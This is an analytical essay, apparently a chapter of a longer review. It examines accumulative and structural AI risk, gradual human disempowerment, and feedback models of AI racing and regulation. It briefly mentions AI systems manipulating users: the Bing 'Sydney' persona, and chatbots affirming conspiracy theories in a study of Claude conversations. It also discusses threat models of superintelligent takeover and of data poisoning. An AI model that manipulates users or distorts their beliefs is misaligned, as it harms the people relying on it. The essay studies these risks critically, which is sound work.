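
Most of the catastrophes on the maps so far have a main cause, usually a superintelligence that takes control at a particular moment. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis, in which AI causes an existential catastrophe through an abrupt, large-scale event. The paper contrasts it with the accumulative hypothesis. Smaller AI harms build up over years and weaken the systems that society depends on, until another shock causes a collapse from which people can't recover. Climate change builds up in a similar way, through many emissions that are each minor.

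Kasirzadeh draws the decisive and accumulative hypotheses as lines on a graph. The blue, decisive line represents a sudden catastrophe. The red, accumulative line zigzags because society partly recovers from each disruption but becomes more fragile over time, until a trigger causes collapse. The time axis has no units, and she doesn't offer the graph as a forecast.

The graph doesn't show causes, so she adds two network diagrams. In the decisive one, a superintelligence's influence spreads through squares representing parts of society until it reaches all of them. In the accumulative one, hexagons represent clusters of AI-related problems, each containing people and institutions, and their combined effects push society into crisis.

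### How damage spreads

Kasirzadeh focuses on three subsystems of global society: the economy, politics and the military. In the economy, AI replaces routine mental work, and most of the gains go to people who can afford to adapt, which widens inequality. In politics, governments use AI to watch their citizens and respond to resistance with more surveillance, which weakens democracy. Military AI affects relations between states, which in turn influence what AI developers build next.

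A disturbance can pass through these subsystems in four stages. It begins small, for example as a software bug. It spreads along existing connections, as when one trading error sets off automated responses across a market. It then grows, because failed components overload their neighbours or AI systems build on one another's mistakes. Once it passes a critical threshold, the whole system changes abruptly.

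Resilience is the ability to absorb such disturbances and recover. In Kasirzadeh's account, accumulating disruptions reduce resilience, which makes each new disruption harder to correct. Dependence on AI could also reduce resilience directly. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, quotes a specialist in food and water security who warns that relying too much on any single technique makes farming less resilient. A variety of crops and methods gives farmers more ways to respond to a shock.

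An invented example shows how a shock that is survivable one year can be fatal later. Suppose society starts with a reserve of 100 points and collapses if the reserve reaches zero. AI harms remove 8 points a year and repairs restore 5. Society can survive a 45-point shock through year 18, but not from year 19 on. If repairs weaken in proportion to the reserve, as Kasirzadeh's account suggests, the shock becomes fatal in year 14. If repairs restore 8 points every year, the reserve stays at 100 and the shock never becomes fatal.

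### The "perfect storm" scenario

Kasirzadeh calls her worked example, set in 2040, "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

By then, AI assistants and internet-connected devices are everywhere. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices, and AI-run networks of hijacked devices attack power grids. Small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. People censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.

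An AI-driven cyberattack then starts the collapse.

| What happens | What makes it worse |
|---|---|
| The attack cuts power on three continents | years of growing digital insecurity |
| Economies and financial markets crash | AI-driven manipulation had already destabilised the markets |
| People protest and riot | disinformation has deepened social divisions, which also hinder efforts to restore order |
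| AI systems fail in hospitals and communication networks | errors that used to be minor grow in the chaos |
| Governments can't coordinate a response | each has its own crisis and broken infrastructure |
| Regional conflicts grow into larger wars | states and armed groups act out of desperation or opportunism, perhaps with AI weapons |

The danger comes from the background problems happening together, because each makes it harder to respond to the others. None of them would have ended civilisation on its own.

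### Trust, power and incentives

*Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) looks for the forces behind many kinds of disaster. It defines structural risks as the dynamics that arise when people develop and deploy advanced AI within society, including chains of events, incentives and imbalances of power. Fossil fuels are a historical example. Coal let industry and cities grow, and that industry later equipped the armies of the Second World War, though nobody built the first coal-fired power stations for that purpose.

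Such a chain can begin in society, as when competition pushes a company to release an untested model, or with the technology itself. For example, if AI makes hidden nuclear weapons easier to find, a country may fear that it couldn't retaliate after a first strike, which makes deterrence less stable. Kilian puts harmful feedback loops in their own category because they can be the main danger, but admits that sorting risks by what came first is something of a chicken-and-egg problem.

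Trust, power and incentives drive these dynamics. Kilian maps each at several levels, from individuals and companies to states and the whole world, so a chain can cross from one level to another. For example, distrust between two states may lead one to put untested AI into its strategic defences. This shifts the balance between attack and defence and could end in a global conflict.

Kilian draws some of the interactions as a causal loop diagram with two reinforcing loops, one for the information ecosystem and one for imbalances of power. One of Kilian's examples shows how an information loop might work. Disinformation lowers trust, governments respond with AI-generated counter-narratives, and these lower trust further. The loop is reinforcing because it has two minus signs (less trust leads to more counter-narratives, and more counter-narratives lead to less trust). Someone who thinks accurate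 government messages would restore trust would change the second sign to a plus, making the loop balancing.

The diagram's caption defines a plus sign as an increase, the misreading that SERC's teaching guide warns about. Readers may therefore overlook that a slower race would make conflict less likely.

The term "structural risk" is hard to define. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (Clarke, 2022), on which Kilian builds, warns that a category of risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries. Kilian reports that some researchers consider most AI risks structural. If they are right, the term is more useful for reminding people to trace a risk back to its causes than for sorting risks.

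### Ordinary harms as causes

Unlike ASI-PATH, the accumulative path can reach its top event without a superintelligence. Its possible causes include deepfakes, insecure devices and job losses, which many people treat as separate from existential risk. No AI has to intend the catastrophe or be able to cause it alone.

Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of advanced AI development for decisive risks, much like controls on nuclear weapons, and a network of bodies that monitor different sectors and share data, as financial regulators do, for accumulative ones. A regulator that tests one model at a time could miss the harm that many ordinary systems do together. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) applies a similar idea to European law. It criticizes the EU's AI Act for sometimes reducing systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced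 models, and argues that the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, identifies this risk better.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) cites Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk hypothesis as related work, though in its account people can lose influence without any sudden collapse. Chin defines gradual loss of control almost exactly as Kasirzadeh defines accumulative risk, including the critical event at the end. But Chin's flowchart instead shows AI taking over paid work until people can't afford to meet their basic needs.

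### The missing threshold

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis depends on a critical threshold, but she leaves its value outside the scope of her paper. She lists what setting one would require, including risk assessment, historical trends, expert consensus and regular updates. The invented example suggests that nobody can set the threshold without first specifying what kind of shock society has to survive. The danger level in that example was 45 points only because the shock removed 45 points, and a shock half that size would have put the danger level much lower.

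Kasirzadeh argues that a weakened society could collapse after a modest shock, but the scenario doesn't illustrate this well. Its trigger is a coordinated attack on power grids across three continents, which would be a disaster even for a healthy society. Someone also has to plan that attack, so the example is partly about misuse. A better example would be a shock that today's world has already survived, with an account of what had changed by 2040.

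Banks are a clearer example. In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), the philosopher Vredenburgh describes how decades of deregulation let banks hold less cash. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so failures didn't lead to stricter rules. The system withstood shocks until reserves fell past a tipping point.

Vredenburgh responds to a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne that estimates the risk from AI by going through the ways humanity might survive it. One of these is a ban on AI after a serious accident. Vredenburgh considers such a ban less likely for some accumulative risks, because a system that absorbs every shock shows no sign that it is close to failing. Vredenburgh thinks researchers should develop tests of society's vulnerability to AI, similar to the stress tests central banks use to estimate how banks would cope with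 sudden shocks.

In the model, humanity can also survive through a technical plateau, in which AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy it. Vredenburgh objects that AI systems with limited abilities could still cause accumulative risk. Cappelen and colleagues reply that their model covers very long periods, so they would not count it as a plateau if weak AI led to human extinction over hundreds of years. This reply keeps the model consistent, but it also means that measuring what AI can do would not be enough to identify a safe plateau.

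They also disagree about precaution. Vredenburgh points out that a rule against policies with a high enough likelihood of very serious harm may never apply to a single decision about AI. If each of 1,000 deployments independently added a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, each would look acceptable, but the combined risk would be about 9.5%. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a point about politics, but argue that an ideal decision-maker would count how each year of development makes the next harder to stop, and would impose a ban once the total risk passed the acceptable level. They concede that it is hard to tell in practice when the risk has passed that level.

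### Which links have evidence

The evidence is strongest for the spread of damage. Kasirzadeh cites research on the 2003 blackouts in North America and Europe. Kilian cites the 2010 "flash crash", when the New York stock market fell by over a thousand points in minutes, partly because of trading algorithms, and the 2017 NotPetya malware, whose consequences were out of proportion to the original attack.

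Some of the background harms are also real. Kasirzadeh cites spyware that targeted opposition politicians in Greece and activists in Poland, and an experiment in which researchers used drug-discovery AI to design toxic compounds. Evidence about the effects on society is thinner. Her evidence for self-censorship under AI surveillance comes partly from qualitative research in Uganda and Zimbabwe, which can show that people censor themselves but not how much AI contributes. Kilian says social media is widely believed to have influenced the Brexit referendum and the 2016 American election, but that belief doesn't establish how large the influence was.

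The last link, from global disorder to permanent collapse, has the least support. The 2003 blackouts and the flash crash are evidence that failures spread, but also that people repair them. Power returned after the blackouts, and share prices regained most of their losses on the day of the crash.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that soon disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic did not cause an irreversible collapse, and connections also let countries help each other. A country with electricity can send engineers and equipment to one without it. Her scenario explains why distrust, war and broken infrastructure would slow recovery, but not why recovery would never happen. The engineered pathogens in the scenario's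 background might be a reason, but they play no part in the final chain of events.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that all the feedback in her scenario makes matters worse, and the objection also covers gradual disempowerment. It is mostly fair. Her graph includes partial recoveries, but in her account of politics even public resistance leads to more surveillance.

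A broader definition of catastrophe would make the last link easier to defend. Vredenburgh would include a future in which people survive with unacceptably low well-being. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that such a future is likely, because they think it would probably require AIs that control humanity and intend this outcome. They also think that AIs competing with people for resources would have as much reason to drive humanity extinct. Their reply doesn't address the case that matters most here, in which broken institutions that neither people nor AIs control cause the low well-being.

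### Measuring resilience

Kilian proposes a structural risk index to track these changes, while accepting that any measurement would be imprecise. It has four dimensions:

- how fast AI advances and spreads
- how far companies and armed forces integrate it
- whether AI policy is improving or getting worse
- how much individuals and organisations depend on it

Analysts would convert each measure to a common scale, such as 1 to 10, and combine the results into one score. If that score is a simple average, a country that scores 9, 9, 1 and 1 gets the same result as one that scores 5 on everything, though the two countries would need different policies. None of the four dimensions directly measures how quickly a society recovers from a shock, which is what the accumulative hypothesis is about.

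The index would also supply starting values for agent-based simulations, in which a programmer gives simulated people, companies and states rules of behaviour, then runs the model hundreds or thousands of times to see what patterns emerge. Kilian would turn the results into scenarios for policymakers and military planners to test in wargames. Kasirzadeh asks for system dynamics simulations instead. Either kind could show under what conditions a collapse happens, but estimating how likely those conditions are would require real figures for harm and repair. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) makes a start by deriving three indicators from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems.

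Without such measurements, the hypothesis is very hard to refute. If most people still have their jobs in 2040, the scenario's details will be wrong, but a supporter can say that the damage is still building up. Years without a collapse are also weak evidence against the hypothesis, because in the invented example the shock takes 18 years to become fatal.

Recovery times would be a fairer test. If AI use keeps growing while societies recover from similar blackouts and market crashes as fast as before, the claim that AI is wearing down their resilience becomes less plausible. AI might speed up recovery by, for example, helping engineers find faults in a power grid. In the invented example, an extra 3 points of repair a year would stop the decline.

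## Feedback loops in gradual disempowerment

In gradual disempowerment, institutions may keep working well but no longer serve the people they used to, whereas in an accumulative catastrophe, weakened institutions eventually collapse. Factories may keep producing goods, courts may keep hearing cases and new films may still come out every day, while people have less and less influence over any of it. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that this could happen without a coup or a sudden jump in AI's abilities.

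Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why large institutions serve people at all. One reason is that people deliberately influence them by voting and choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions depend on people. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas spread only if people repeat them. An institution that treats people badly enough loses what it needs from them. This protection is easy to overlook because it has always existed. AI could remove it by doing the work, generating the tax revenue and writing the songs.

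"Gradual Disempowerment" has two figures, a plot of wages and a diagram of how the economy, the state and culture interact. An appendix describes six links among the three but doesn't mark them as positive or negative. The signed loops below are therefore reconstructions from the paper's prose, and someone else might draw them differently.

### Three loops with the same shape

Each column of the table is a loop, read from top to bottom and then back to the top. The last column gives the sign of the link to the next row.

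| Step | Economy | State | Culture | Link to next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI's share of | paid work | the tax base, administration and policing | writing, recommending and conversation | − |
| 2. Dependence on people | people's share of income | the state's need for its citizens | people's influence on which ideas spread | + |
| 3. Service to people | production for ordinary customers | attention to citizens' interests | how well culture serves people | + |
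| 4. Protection of human roles | investment in human skills and jobs | laws that keep people involved | resistance to AI's influence | − (back to 1) |

With two minus signs, each loop is reinforcing.

Competition pushes firms to replace workers with AI, because a firm that pays people for work AI does more cheaply loses customers to firms that use AI. As wages shrink, companies earn less by selling to wage earners and more by selling to the owners and operators of AI. People who expect AI to take over an occupation also have less reason to train for it, so human skills may decline before AI can match them. Chin's flowchart of gradual loss of control includes this economic route but has no arrow leading back to the start.

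Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose people receive 60% of all income, and their income grows by 2% a year while the whole economy grows by 20%. After 20 years people are on average almost 50% richer, but their share has fallen to about 2%. Absolute disempowerment, in which people can't meet basic needs, could follow if the other 98% of the economy competes with them for land and electricity.

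The closest historical comparison for the state is the rentier state, which lives on oil or other resources instead of its citizens' work. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing the tokens (small pieces of text) that AI models process, uses this comparison but overstates it by including Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens live in abject poverty. Both have fairly high average incomes and extensive public services. They are better evidence that a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes can give them little political say, which is only half of what "attention to citizens' interests" covers. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has kept both its welfare state and its elections, so the effect of resource income also depends on which institutions exist when the money arrives.

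A token tax could pay for benefits that keep people's incomes up, which would weaken the economic loop. But it would also shift the source of government revenue from workers to AI, and according to *Position*, that shift is what makes governments lose interest in their citizens. Paying the money directly to citizens by law might reduce this problem, since officials would have less control over it.

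Governments also need people to enforce their decisions. Soldiers and police officers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and this has limited what rulers dare to do. An AI-run security service would remove that limit, along with much of the threat of revolution.

The argument about culture is based on an analogy with evolution. Beliefs compete for attention, and a belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them. AI systems could create and spread ideas without needing healthy human communities. They could also produce new variants faster than societies learn to resist the harmful ones.

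Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, considers culture the most dangerous of the three domains because its loss is "self-concealing". People notice when they lose a job, but if their tastes and values shift, they may feel only that they now want something else. Sahoo draws the process as a circle in which AI produces content, algorithms select it, people consume it, and it becomes training data for the next AI. Sahoo's example is "Sydney", the volatile and manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. News stories and posts about Sydney probably became training data, and researchers could later get other companies' models to imitate it. The arrows in the diagram show where content goes rather than which factors increase or decrease others, so it can't show whether human influence shrinks with each round.

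### How one domain affects the others

The six cross-links connect each pair of domains in both directions. Any of them could spread a loss of human influence, but most could also help to stop it. The examples here are a reconstruction.

| Link | How it could spread the loss | How it could limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Economy → state | AI-run firms pay most of the taxes and for most of the lobbying | people who lose work vote for limits |
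| Economy → culture | the owners of AI pay for most media | audiences pay extra for human work |
| State → economy | governments remove rules that slow AI adoption | taxes and benefits keep incomes up |
| State → culture | officials use AI for propaganda | laws restrict manipulative AI companions |
| Culture → economy | people come to prefer AI services | customers boycott them |
| Culture → state | voters want AI to make public decisions | voters distrust AI and punish its supporters |

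Sahoo's *Memetic Capture* follows one path through these links. Misaligned culture produces misaligned politics, which produces bad economic regulation, which speeds up AI adoption, which makes culture worse. All four links are positive, so the loop is reinforcing. The loop could start at any of these points, so the claim that culture comes first needs separate evidence. As evidence, the paper says that social media algorithms have already shifted election results, but its only source dates from 2014.

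The total loss from a reinforcing loop can also level off. Suppose AI takes 10 points of influence from people in one domain, and each later loss is 40% as large as the one before. The losses are 10, 4, 1.6 and so on, and add up to about 17 points. Now suppose there are three such domains, and a loss in one also causes a loss 20% as large in each of the others. If people first lose 10 points in every domain, they lose 8 more in each in the next round (4 through the domain's own loop and 2 from each of the other domains), and eventually lose 50 in each. If the cross-links are 35% instead of 20%, people lose 11 points per domain in the next round and 12.1 in the one after, and the losses keep growing until they have no influence left.

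Three loops that are each harmless alone can therefore be disastrous together. This is the best argument for studying the domains as one system, but it also shows that much depends on how strong the links are, which the map doesn't include.

One critic asked why the three domains wouldn't reinforce each other in the good direction, since they start out serving people fairly well. A reinforcing loop amplifies a push in either direction. For example, well-paid citizens can fund independent media and elect governments that protect their incomes. The paper's argument therefore has to rely on AI pushing steadily the other way as it becomes cheaper and better than people at more and more tasks. The dispute is then about how strong that push is and whether anything opposes it.

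Kulveit and colleagues consider using one domain to correct problems in another, for example by having the state tax AI companies and support the unemployed. They worry that this moves the burden to another domain without removing it. The more people rely on the state for their income, the more they lose if the state stops responding to their interests.

### Disempowerment spirals

In *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt (2025) use the example of a city where organised crime takes hold to explain why people might not stop a problem even when it becomes serious. The criminals intimidate witnesses and corrupt the police, which weakens the city's ability to fight crime, so the criminals can intimidate and corrupt more people. The threat lowers the capacity to respond (minus), and that capacity lowers the threat (minus), so the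 loop is reinforcing.

They divide the capacity to respond into three parts: reasoning (noticing the problem and working out what to do), implementation (being able to do it), and coordination (getting others to join in). These parts loosely match the three domains of gradual disempowerment. A distorted culture mainly damages reasoning, a loss of income and skills damages implementation, and an unresponsive state damages coordination.

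The point of no return usually comes long before the end. A country that loses the factories it needs to make weapons may have lost the war while its army is still fighting. Disempowerment can also leave a society vulnerable to other dangers, much as HIV destroys the immune system and patients then die of infections that a healthy person would survive. A society that had handed most of its decisions to AI might fail to handle an ordinary pandemic. In this respect, gradual disempowerment overlaps with accumulative risk.

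Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt think that most existential risks involve such a spiral, but say they have no tight argument for this. The pattern also occurs in cults, bankruptcies, depression and military defeat, and some people recover from each of these. Police forces have also broken powerful criminal gangs. Identifying a spiral is a reason to compare how fast the threat grows with how fast people can rebuild their capacity to respond, but it doesn't predict how a particular case will end.

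### From delegation to lost capacity

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, tries to model such a spiral mathematically. The chain begins with information systems that promote whatever provokes the most outrage. Governments respond to visible crises and neglect slow dangers. Human deliberation then looks like a bottleneck, so institutions delegate more decisions to AI. With less practice, officials lose the skill to challenge the AI's recommendations and delegate still more. Meanwhile, the AI keeps pursuing the values people originally gave it, which nobody can update, and elections continue but no longer decide much.

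The central equation describes human decision-making capacity, *C*, from one year to the next:

$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1 - \delta D_t - \alpha U_t)$$

*D* is the share of decisions that the institution delegates, and *U* is 1 in years when human capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets δ, the annual loss from delegation, at 8%, and α, the annual loss from disuse, at 9%. If an institution delegates everything and its people never exercise their judgement, capacity falls by 17% a year and halves in under four years. In a second equation, delegation rises as capacity falls, which completes the feedback loop.

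The expression in brackets can't be greater than 1, so capacity can fall or stay level but never rise. Sahoo tests slower and faster rates of loss and finds that decline becomes irreversible after 40 to 50 years in the slowest case and 8 to 12 in the fastest. The equation has no term for training, hiring or learning, so the decline is an assumption, but Sahoo treats irreversible decline in every case as a sign that the result is robust. Sahoo also reports a recovery in capacity under a full set of reforms, which the printed equation can't produce.

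A small change shows how much this matters. Suppose an institution delegates in proportion to the capacity it has lost, so one with 70% of its original capacity delegates 30% of its decisions. Leave out disuse, and let training restore a fraction *r* of the missing capacity each year:

$$C_{t+1} = C_t - 0.08\,C_t(1 - C_t) + r(1 - C_t)$$

| Missing capacity rebuilt each year | Result after a small initial loss |
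|---|---|
| none | capacity falls towards zero |
| 5% | capacity settles at 62.5% of its original level |
| 10% | capacity returns to its original level |

Sahoo's equation has no term for rebuilding, although the value of that term determines whether the same spiral ends in ruin, a partial loss or full recovery. Sahoo argues separately that rebuilding becomes unaffordable below some threshold, because the money would always bring quicker returns if spent on AI. That worry is reasonable, but the equation can't show when rebuilding fails unless it includes rebuilding.

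The evidence for the rates is also weak. The figure for delegation draws partly on losses of in-house skill when governments hired private contractors, which is at least a similar situation. For disuse, the paper claims that complex skills fade by 10% to 20% a month without practice, but the 2009 article it cites for this is titled "No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory".

To check the model against history, Sahoo classifies US federal spending as either prevention or emergency response. Sahoo reports that prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, in constant dollars, and from about 86% to 52% of all federal spending. The percentages can't be right, because total federal spending in 2007 was about $2.7 trillion, which makes $150 billion around 5% of it. They may be shares of the two categories combined. Even then, they would show at most that crises crowd out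 prevention. Almost the whole period came before governments could delegate much to advanced AI, so the data can't show whether delegation destroys capacity.

The proposed remedies are easier to understand as ways to break or weaken links in the loop. Protecting prevention budgets during crises would break the link from outrage to lost capacity. Requiring people to deliberate on important decisions would keep them in practice, but it would slow government. Limits on corporate political spending would weaken the economy's influence on the state. Sahoo also warns that a formal right to challenge an AI's decisions could backfire if challenges almost never succeed, because the procedure would make further delegation to AI look legitimate.

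### Resistance

Jedlička's 2026 paper on the "social singularity" disputes the proposed mechanism of gradual disempowerment. It argues that gradual scenarios treat people as passive, when in reality people interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back. This creates a balancing loop in which job losses lead to protest (plus), protest leads to limits on AI (plus), and limits reduce job losses (minus).

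English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American writers demanded rules on the use of AI in their 2023 strike, and others have held hunger strikes against frontier AI development and tried to sabotage models by poisoning their training data. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than weavers were.

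People may also react before the harm arrives. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a point at which the expectation of transformative AI changes society so much that it redirects AI's development. A forecast of disempowerment could then prove false because it alarmed people into acting. People who act early do so before the spiral has weakened their capacity to respond.

Jedlička overstates the point that gradual scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback. Kulveit and colleagues discuss using one domain to correct another, although they doubt it would work. Jedlička is right that they say little about organised conflict and mostly assume AI-equipped security forces could contain a revolt.

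The historical examples support Jedlička's view that the near future will be turbulent more than they support the hope that protest will protect people later. By Jedlička's account, the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and the film studios negotiated with writers whose work they still wanted. If AI could write the scripts, the same strike would put little pressure on the studios. The balancing loop is therefore strongest early on and weakens as AI improves and employers need workers less.

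Countries may also take different paths. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, China's government can keep tight control over deployment, and the United States has relied largely on voluntary rules. To be "global and permanent", in the paper's phrase, disempowerment has to happen in all of them. One region that keeps people in charge might prevent it, unless competition with less careful regions forces that region to give up human control.

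Jedlička does not model how strong these forces are, and accepts that governments could suppress a revolt and strengthen the existing order. The theory also allows for a long, quiet decline followed by a sudden uprising, so it is hard to test, because both calm and unrest would fit it.

### How well institutions served people before AI

Kulveit and colleagues say that today's institutions are "fairly aligned", meaning they broadly produce what people want, though a footnote adds that this doesn't make them just or fully satisfactory. A critic objected that the damage may already be well advanced. In a 2014 study of 1,779 American policy questions, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that citizens generally lost when most of them disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. The share of American adults in the lowest literacy groups rose from 19% in 2017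 to 28% in 2023, too early for AI to be the main cause.

If the critic is right, the spiral is more worrying, because society starts closer to the point of no return and governments may be slow to notice or correct the problem. But the same evidence counts against the paper's central link. The American government depended on its citizens' work and taxes throughout Gilens and Page's study period, 1981 to 2002. If ordinary people still had little independent influence on policy, dependence protects them less than the paper assumes, and losing that dependence would change less. Gilens and Page note that ordinary citizens often got what they wanted because the wealthy wanted it too. It is unclear whether that agreement would survive in an economy that no longer needed most people's work.

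### Owners and voters

People could lose every job and still receive an income if they own the AI. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper, predicts that human owners will stay in control as long as their AI systems are well aligned. People could have AI invest for them, much as savers now use fund managers, and governments could tax the profits. This would break the first link in the economic loop, because AI could do all the work without lowering people's share of income.

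Defenders of the paper replied that someone who loses their savings today can still work, but someone who lives entirely on investments cannot recover from losing them. Property rights therefore matter more in such an economy, and they last only as long as the state enforces them. Defenders added that in 2025 most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI, so the early gains went to a small group. The critic answered that this concentrates wealth among the people who can invest rather than transferring it to AI.

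This answer is right about humanity as a whole, but it won't reassure most individuals. If 1% of people own nearly all the AI, companies will produce what that 1% wants, and the loop still operates for everyone else. Ownership balances the loop only to the extent that many people share it. The critique's guess is that gradual disempowerment is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of human power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Someone can accept that the loops exist and still agree with this guess, because the loops could lead to oligarchy in a map with separate nodes for "the rich" and "everyone else".

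Voting is a second possible check. If people are going hungry while resources go to AI projects, a politician should be able to win by promising to stop this. This check fails only if votes stop affecting what the government does or voters stop wanting change. Kulveit's example of formal power without real power is the British monarchy, where officials still collect taxes in the king's name but he can't spend them as he likes. A reader pointed out that English and French kings did not lose power peacefully, since Charles I and Louis XVI were both executed after conflicts with their parliaments. This suggests that people who hold formal power may notice they are losing real power and fight to keep it.

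Voters might also come to want the wrong things. According to the critique, people with money will favour AI systems that are good for them, so harmful culture will lose its audience. Kulveit objected that this treats people's preferences as fixed, when culture forms them. The reader who had brought up the kings was more hopeful. The French court read witty critics of the aristocracy such as Voltaire partly because few of its defenders were as entertaining. AI could make good writing cheap for every side. Even if people who favour human control could pay for only 1% of all content, that might be enough to make their content as engaging as the rest. This works only if people can still choose what they see, and in Sahoo's account recommendation algorithms take over that choice.

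### When delegation helps people

The critique's most basic objection is that handing decisions to AI may be good for people. Human officials can be selfish, closed-minded or incompetent, and an aligned AI might serve citizens better. This disputes the claim behind all three loops, that institutions serve people *because* the institutions depend on them. A well-aligned AI could serve people without needing anything from them, as parents look after a baby. Institutions would then serve people better, not worse, as AI made more of the decisions.

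Kulveit replied to a critic that the outcome depends on whom the AI is aligned to. If a government's AI serves the president personally, the country becomes a dictatorship. If it serves the government as an institution, it may protect that institution's interests while the people nominally in charge approve whatever it recommends. Even if each AI does what its owner asked, the combined result could be something nobody wanted. The critic found this hard to believe, since officials would probably see it coming and change the AI's goals. Whether they could do so depends on competition as well as technical skill, because an official who slows down to keep control may lose to a rival who doesn't.

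Another question in the critique is whether people could deal with these problems as they appear. The spiral is the main reason to doubt that they can, but it applies only if their ability to respond shrinks early. If AI advisers help people understand what is happening and coordinate, that ability could grow along with the threat.

### Data from individual users

The largest 2026 dataset on AI and disempowerment consists of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude, which Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed in *Who's in Charge?* (2026). They looked for cases in which the AI might distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by agreeing with a conspiracy theory or writing a romantic message that the user sends unchanged. Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, reports that fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases,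 which could still mean tens of thousands a day given how many people use AI. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment.

If disempowering answers get higher ratings and developers train models to get high ratings, training will produce more such answers unless something else prevents it. That would be a small reinforcing loop inside a company. The study supports the link from disempowering answers to higher ratings, but doesn't measure how much those ratings change later models.

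It can't test the society-wide loops, because these concern whether institutions still need people. A worker who uses AI sensibly, with their beliefs and values intact, can still lose their job. A government could stop depending on wage taxes even if no citizen ever had a distorted conversation. The rate of severe cases, whether low or high, is therefore weak evidence for or against gradual disempowerment.

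*Who's in Charge?* suggests how the two levels might connect. Before AI competes with people directly, teams of people and AI will probably compete with people working alone. If the teams win because they are more efficient, but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while people are still doing part of it. To test this, researchers would have to compare the teams' work with that of people working alone and see which employers choose.

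AI's effect on one person may even be the opposite of its effect when many people use it. A citizen who uses AI to write a persuasive letter to a legislator gains influence. If a million citizens do the same, the legislator may stop reading letters or have another AI summarise them. Every writer could then end up with less influence than before, even though a survey would find that they felt AI had helped them.

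## Feedback models of AI racing and regulation

How much public resistance slows AI depends on how quickly public anger leads to legislation and how far AI advances in the meantime. The MTAIR map can't show this because racing is an input that nothing else in the map can change. *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* (WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, June 2026) describes a simulation in which AI progress and regulation affect each other.

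The model came out of the same edition of AI Safety Camp as the doom-debate map. The camp's brief was to map the routes to an international treaty pausing AI development. The treaty was chosen as a focal point for thinking about feedback, not necessarily as the best policy, but the brief listed PauseAI, a movement that campaigns for a pause, and its allies as the intended users.

### From causal stories to a simulation

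The team first tried to build the model directly in Insight Maker, a simulation program, but produced detailed subsystems that they couldn't connect. They then wrote "causal stories", plain-English summaries of feedback loops. Half of the team searched for research that supported or challenged each story, while the other half drew the most important stories as linked mind maps. After that, they turned the linked maps into stocks, flows and equations. When a step was hard to specify, they took this as a sign that they didn't understand it and went back to the research.

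To limit the model's size, the team included a node only if it helped complete a loop in one of the stories. Each story had to concern limits on AI capability and be supported by research. Requiring loops is sensible for a model of feedback, but it leaves little room for outside events, such as an election decided by food prices, which can change AI policy without being part of any loop.

The finished model has three layers. "Reality" contains the technology and the market, "Perception" contains present and future harms, and "Response" contains activism, industry influence, public concern and regulation. Regulation then feeds back into "Reality".

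| Loop | How it runs | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Capability growth | better AI → better research tools and more investment → better AI | reinforcing |
| Safety research | better AI → better safety tools and more advanced models to study → more control | balancing |
| Public grievance | better AI → present harms and future risk → grievance → regulation → slower progress | balancing |
| Industry influence | better AI → economic dependence on AI → lobbying → less regulation → faster progress | reinforcing |

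The safety loop is weaker than it looks because a method that controls today's systems may not control more powerful ones. If safety methods improve by 20% in a year while systems become 50% more powerful, control relative to power falls by a fifth.

Companies can drive the industry loop without their lobbyists defeating a bill, by making voluntary promises that reduce the apparent need for binding rules or by narrowing the meaning of "safety" to minor problems. Regulators' goals also shift if people come to talk about AI mainly in terms of rivalry with another country. The team thinks a visible scandal could disrupt all of these processes.

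The grievance loop adds together two kinds of complaint. People angry about their electricity bills and people afraid of extinction both push for regulation, although they may want very different rules.

### The capacity-and-limiter model

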